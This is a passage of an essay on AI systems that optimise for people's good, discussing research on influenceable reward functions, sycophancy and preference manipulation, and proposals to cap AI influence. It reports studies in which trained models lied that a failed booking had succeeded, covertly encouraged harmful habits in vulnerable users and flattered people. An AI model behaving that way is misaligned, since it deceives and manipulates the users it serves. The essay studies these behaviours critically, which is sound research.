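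The reversal test also supports small changes better than large ones. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for a very large change, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Suppose a dog's mental capacity is 1 and it would be happiest at 3. Raising the capacity to 2 would help the dog, but raising it to 100 would take it far past the best level. Someone who accepts the test has a reason to try giving a dog a slightly better memory, but would need further evidence at each later step toward human-level intelligence.

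## AI systems that optimise for a person's good

A benefactor who improves a dog in small steps needs a way to tell whether each step has helped. Developers of AI systems likewise need a way to tell whether they are helping their users, and they often rely on convenient measures such as clicks, ratings and hours of use. But a system can raise these measures by changing its users as well as by helping them.

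Suppose a video site trains its recommendation system to maximise the time people spend watching. The system recommends different videos to many viewers, and training makes it repeat the choices that led to more watching. Some choices increase viewing time by giving viewers what they already want, and others by changing what they want. The site may have only a few films that a woman with demanding tastes would enjoy. If a month of celebrity gossip makes her want more of it, the site can keep supplying it. Training then strengthens the choices that changed her taste, although nobody at the company meant to change it.

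The bee's benefactor could take a similar shortcut by giving the bee a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. A recommendation system can find its shortcut by trial and error.

### A reward function that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of the problem. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked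 for help.

Many training methods rely on a model called a Markov decision process. At each step, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Because R never changes, this model cannot represent Alice's change of mind.

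Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes their beliefs, moods, preferences and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ. The system's action now affects the next θ as well as the next s, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. They say that a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the different ways in which their reward function might develop, compared with doing nothing.

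In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can leave him alone or show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist. If it later leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. The original Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores being left alone at −100 and seeing conspiracy theories at 100. Over three steps, the better plan depends on which Bob's scores are used.

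| Whose judgement counts | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (initial preferences) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step (current preferences) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show him conspiracy theories |
| Bob as he is at the end (final preferences) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show him conspiracy theories |

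Scoring by current preferences lets the system make up for Bob's initial dislike by the third step, although it seems reasonable to have the person living through each moment judge it. Some recommendation systems do something close to this by counting each click as it happens. Scoring by final preferences protects Bob even less. With only one step, changing him would score 100 and leaving him alone would score 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. An answer that flatters them or hides something can therefore get a high rating.

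Optimising for initial preferences protects Bob only because he starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he began to have doubts. A system with this objective can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet, he hates it. The assistant would go on encouraging him because it serves the preferences he had at the start.

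The disagreements about the bee also apply to these objectives. Scoring by current preferences is like adding up satisfied desires, including new ones. Scoring by initial preferences is like counting only the wants a being already has, which gave no weight to the adult's love of the cello. Scoring by final preferences means judging the outcome by the preferences of the being that the benefactor has produced.

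Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better formula exists. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had some energy. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people think the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers gives the same answer for both. A fuller description might include how each change comes about, but Carroll and colleagues reply that developers will find it very hard to include everything relevant, especially for a system that affects people's hobbies, holidays and politics at once.

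Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that scores by current preferences and considers only the next step won't make Bob a conspiracy theorist, because the gain from changing him comes later. But it may show people clickbait, which gets their attention now and loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues prove a result about longer horizons for a simple setting with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If a person's average reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that scores by current preferences and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them. For example, a change that subtracts 100 units once and then adds 0.1 units at every step breaks even after 1,000 steps. A benefactor with unlimited time could justify almost any lasting change to a bee in this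 way.

Their most cautious proposal permits a policy only if every possible version of the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the system should choose one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. This rule protects Bob, but it leaves Diana on the couch because the tired Diana objects. The rule becomes stricter as the system becomes more powerful. A benefactor who could give a bee any mind could give it one that hated whatever the benefactor was planning, and if that mind had a veto, the benefactor could not act.

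### What happens when models learn from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the mechanism by training small language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to lie that the booking had gone through, which changed only what users believed, or to change what they wanted by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

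In another setting, with therapy-like conversations, some users rewarded the model for approving of a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character. It encouraged their habit while giving everyone else sensible advice.

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, trained models that wrote out their reasoning before answering almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but it shows that a system can describe its actions as being for someone's good when its training rewarded only that person's approval.

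Simulated users may be easier to exploit than people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how real people respond to sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

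In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and then saw either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the readers' verdict. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would make it more sycophantic.

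This experiment is good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement, because it assigned people to chatbots at random. But it measured what they thought and intended straight after one conversation, so it doesn't show that flattery changes their values in a lasting way.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over actions that should express their own values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those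 about software.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written. They later regretted it, and some said, "It wasn't me." In 0.048%, users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them, and most of these users reaffirmed their beliefs rather than expressing regret. Asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the AI's influence would therefore have missed many of the worst cases. Sharma and colleagues found no clear instance in which Claude had changed a user's value judgements, but such a change might take years and is unlikely to be visible in a single conversation.

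Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of these distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that approval is a poor guide to what is good for people, but it might also reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

Developers say they want their models to do more than win users' approval. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to help users rather than flatter them or always agree. Whether models follow such instructions depends on how companies train them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that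 made its models too flattering. They also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their well-being does not improve.

### Aiming at well-being over a longer period

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode, and could then ask the AI to act as a concierge that does what they say, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The AI would have to explain briefly why when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

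One of their examples is a person who keeps asking an AI whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If the AI repeats it for weeks, the person can put off looking at the situation honestly, and a system that scores each reply separately won't detect that delay.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to correct it. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. Developers could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The method that takes the most resources is to compare whole courses of conversation by their results, such as how much people later regret. Companies could follow up with willing users after days or weeks, and use established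 questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale in their studies.

Critics may object that such measurements are noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that they are difficult, and want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who consent. But they argue that optimising for engagement, the usual alternative, also affects people's lives in the long run, without anyone checking how. They answer the charge of paternalism by noting that users can choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and switch back. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to check these too.

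A longer-term measure should catch many harms that a thumbs-up misses, but an AI can still influence it. People can become more satisfied with their lives because they expect less, as happens with adaptive preferences, and they may regret less because they have stopped thinking about the alternatives. An AI that plans over months also has more ways to change someone than one that plans a single reply. Anderson and colleagues want training to put explicit limits on manipulation, but they do not define it precisely enough for a training process to measure.

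### A cap on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to make such limits precise. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should control how this happens. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints, one of which limits how far the system may shift the person's preferences from what they would have been under some baseline.

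Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and those expected under the baseline. The total of Δ(t) over the period may not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a smaller limit. Kanwal and Tran leave both numbers and the measure of distance open. They suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence as one possible measure, which runs from 0 bits for identical probability distributions to 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

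Suppose someone would be equally likely to spend a free evening reading or watching videos, but after months with an AI system they choose videos 90% of the time. To find the divergence between 50/50 and 90/10, we first average the two, which gives 70/30. We then compare each of them with the average:

- For 50/50, the comparison gives 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126.
- For 90/10, it gives 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168.

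The divergence is the average of these two figures, about 0.147 bits, so the change would exceed a limit of 0.1 bits but not one of 0.2. A shift from 50/50 to 70/30 has a divergence of only about 0.03 bits, so halving the shift reduces the divergence by much more than half. The system can't get round the limit by changing the person's preferences gradually, because the divergence is always measured from the baseline rather than from the previous week's preferences.

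A drawback of the budget is that it could rule out a permanent love of reading but allow a brief craze. If developers checked every month and the person kept their new habit, the system would use another 0.147 bits each time. With a budget of 1 bit, it would be within the limit after six months (0.88 bits) and over it after seven (1.03 bits).

Another problem is that the formula compares expected preferences. If a system were equally likely to push someone to 90/10 or to 10/90, the average would be 50/50 and the system would score zero, even though it was certain to change the person a great deal. Developers could avoid this by measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging the distances.

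A more basic objection is that the measure cannot distinguish learning from manipulation. Suppose a patient has no preference between two medicines, then shifts to 90/10 because the AI correctly explains that one has worse side effects. If the AI had lied about the side effects, the patient could have shifted just as far, and the divergence would be the same 0.147 bits.

Besides the cap, Kanwal and Tran forbid a system to make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate on average, which would rule out the lie. This does little to prevent influence that involves no false belief, such as months of short videos that leave someone unable to enjoy a novel. For such cases they require that the person, looking back at the end, not wish things had gone differently. This is the final-preference test that Bob the conspiracy theorist passed with 300 points, and the person looking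 back has preferences that the system helped to produce.

The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might have to match the effects of a human tutor rather than those of no teaching, so that ordinary learning would not count against it. They admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where someone may need help to regain control. If a gambler would choose the casino over dinner with friends nine times out of ten, bringing them back to 50/50 counts as the same 0.147-bit change as creating that preference from 50/50. Someone has to decide which changes are improvements in order to treat the two cases differently.

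The two proposals have complementary weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues give an AI a better goal than approval, but leave it many ways to pursue that goal. The cap restricts those ways but doesn't specify which changes are worth making. An AI could combine the proposals by pursuing a person's long-term well-being within a limit on its influence, and the limit could be higher for people who had asked for a coach. This would rule out some benefits, such as a quick recovery from an addiction that the person doesn't yet want to give up. That seems an acceptable loss while nobody can reliably measure either well-being or manipulation.

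### People as the simple beneficiaries

People who use today's chatbots can often tell when they are getting bad advice. A far more capable AI might understand people as well as a benefactor could understand a bee, while people would understand very little of what it could do for them. Humans would then be the simple beneficiaries, and the AI might soon see no further way to benefit them.

Bostrom calls goals resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them fully or almost fully. Many human wants seem to be like this. People need only so much food and warmth, and spending time with a few friends takes almost no resources. Even wants that can never be fully satisfied can sometimes be mostly satisfied with a small share of the available resources. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit to a person's welfare, a person with 10⁴⁰ units of resources has a welfare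 of 40. With 0.01% of that, or 10³⁶ units, they would still have a welfare of 36, which is 90% as much. People could therefore do well under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humanity keeps 0.01% of all resources. A being whose welfare rose in direct proportion to its resources would lose 99.99% of its welfare if it kept the same share.

Some human goals cannot be fully satisfied, however many resources are available. If two neighbours each want to be the richer one, no amount of money will satisfy both. Someone who wants as many happy lives to exist as possible could always use the resources of another galaxy. But most of what people want for themselves, apart from status and perhaps endless life, seems to require few resources compared with what an advanced civilisation could provide. An AI that cared even slightly about people as they are would not need to neglect them to save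 resources.

Having wants that are easy to satisfy protects people from neglect more than from improvement. Once an AI had given someone health, safety, company and interesting things to do, it could add much more to their welfare only by giving them a longer life, new wants or greater capacities. If it were trying to benefit them as much as possible, it would have the same reason for remaking them that the benefactor has for remaking the bee.

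Whether such an AI would preserve people depends on what it counts as their good. If it judged everything by the preferences people had when its developers trained it, it might preserve them too rigidly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a fixed set of values fails to allow for changes in society, since values shift between generations. An AI of this kind in 1800 might have protected opinions about slavery that people later gave up. If it instead added up how satisfied people were at each moment, it would have a reason to turn them into whatever was easiest to satisfy, or into beings that could feel far more satisfaction than people can. A cap on the AI's influence would slow either change, but the cap would need a baseline of what humanity would have become without AI, and over centuries that would be largely guesswork.

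Unlike the bee, people can say whether they want to change. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, reward functions score what a system does in the world, and reflect a person's views about changing from one reward function to another only indirectly. They list this as a limitation, and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes explicitly could help distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

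Giving people a say helps only if the AI has not shaped their answer. In Sharma and colleagues' data, people often asked for Claude's influence, such as verdicts on their partners and scripts for their messages, and rarely objected to what it gave them. Sharma and colleagues fear that in the extreme case, people who had stopped making their own judgements could become "substrates" through which AI lives. Such people might be healthy and content, and would never have refused anything. An AI would have to protect people's ability to say no before asking them about enhancement, or their answer would not be meaningful.

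Such an AI would give up very little by respecting a refusal. Someone who chose to remain an ordinary human being could live extremely well on a tiny share of the AI's resources, and the AI could still offer greater capacities to anyone who wanted them. The person who refused would lose far more, because they might miss more good than any human life has ever contained.
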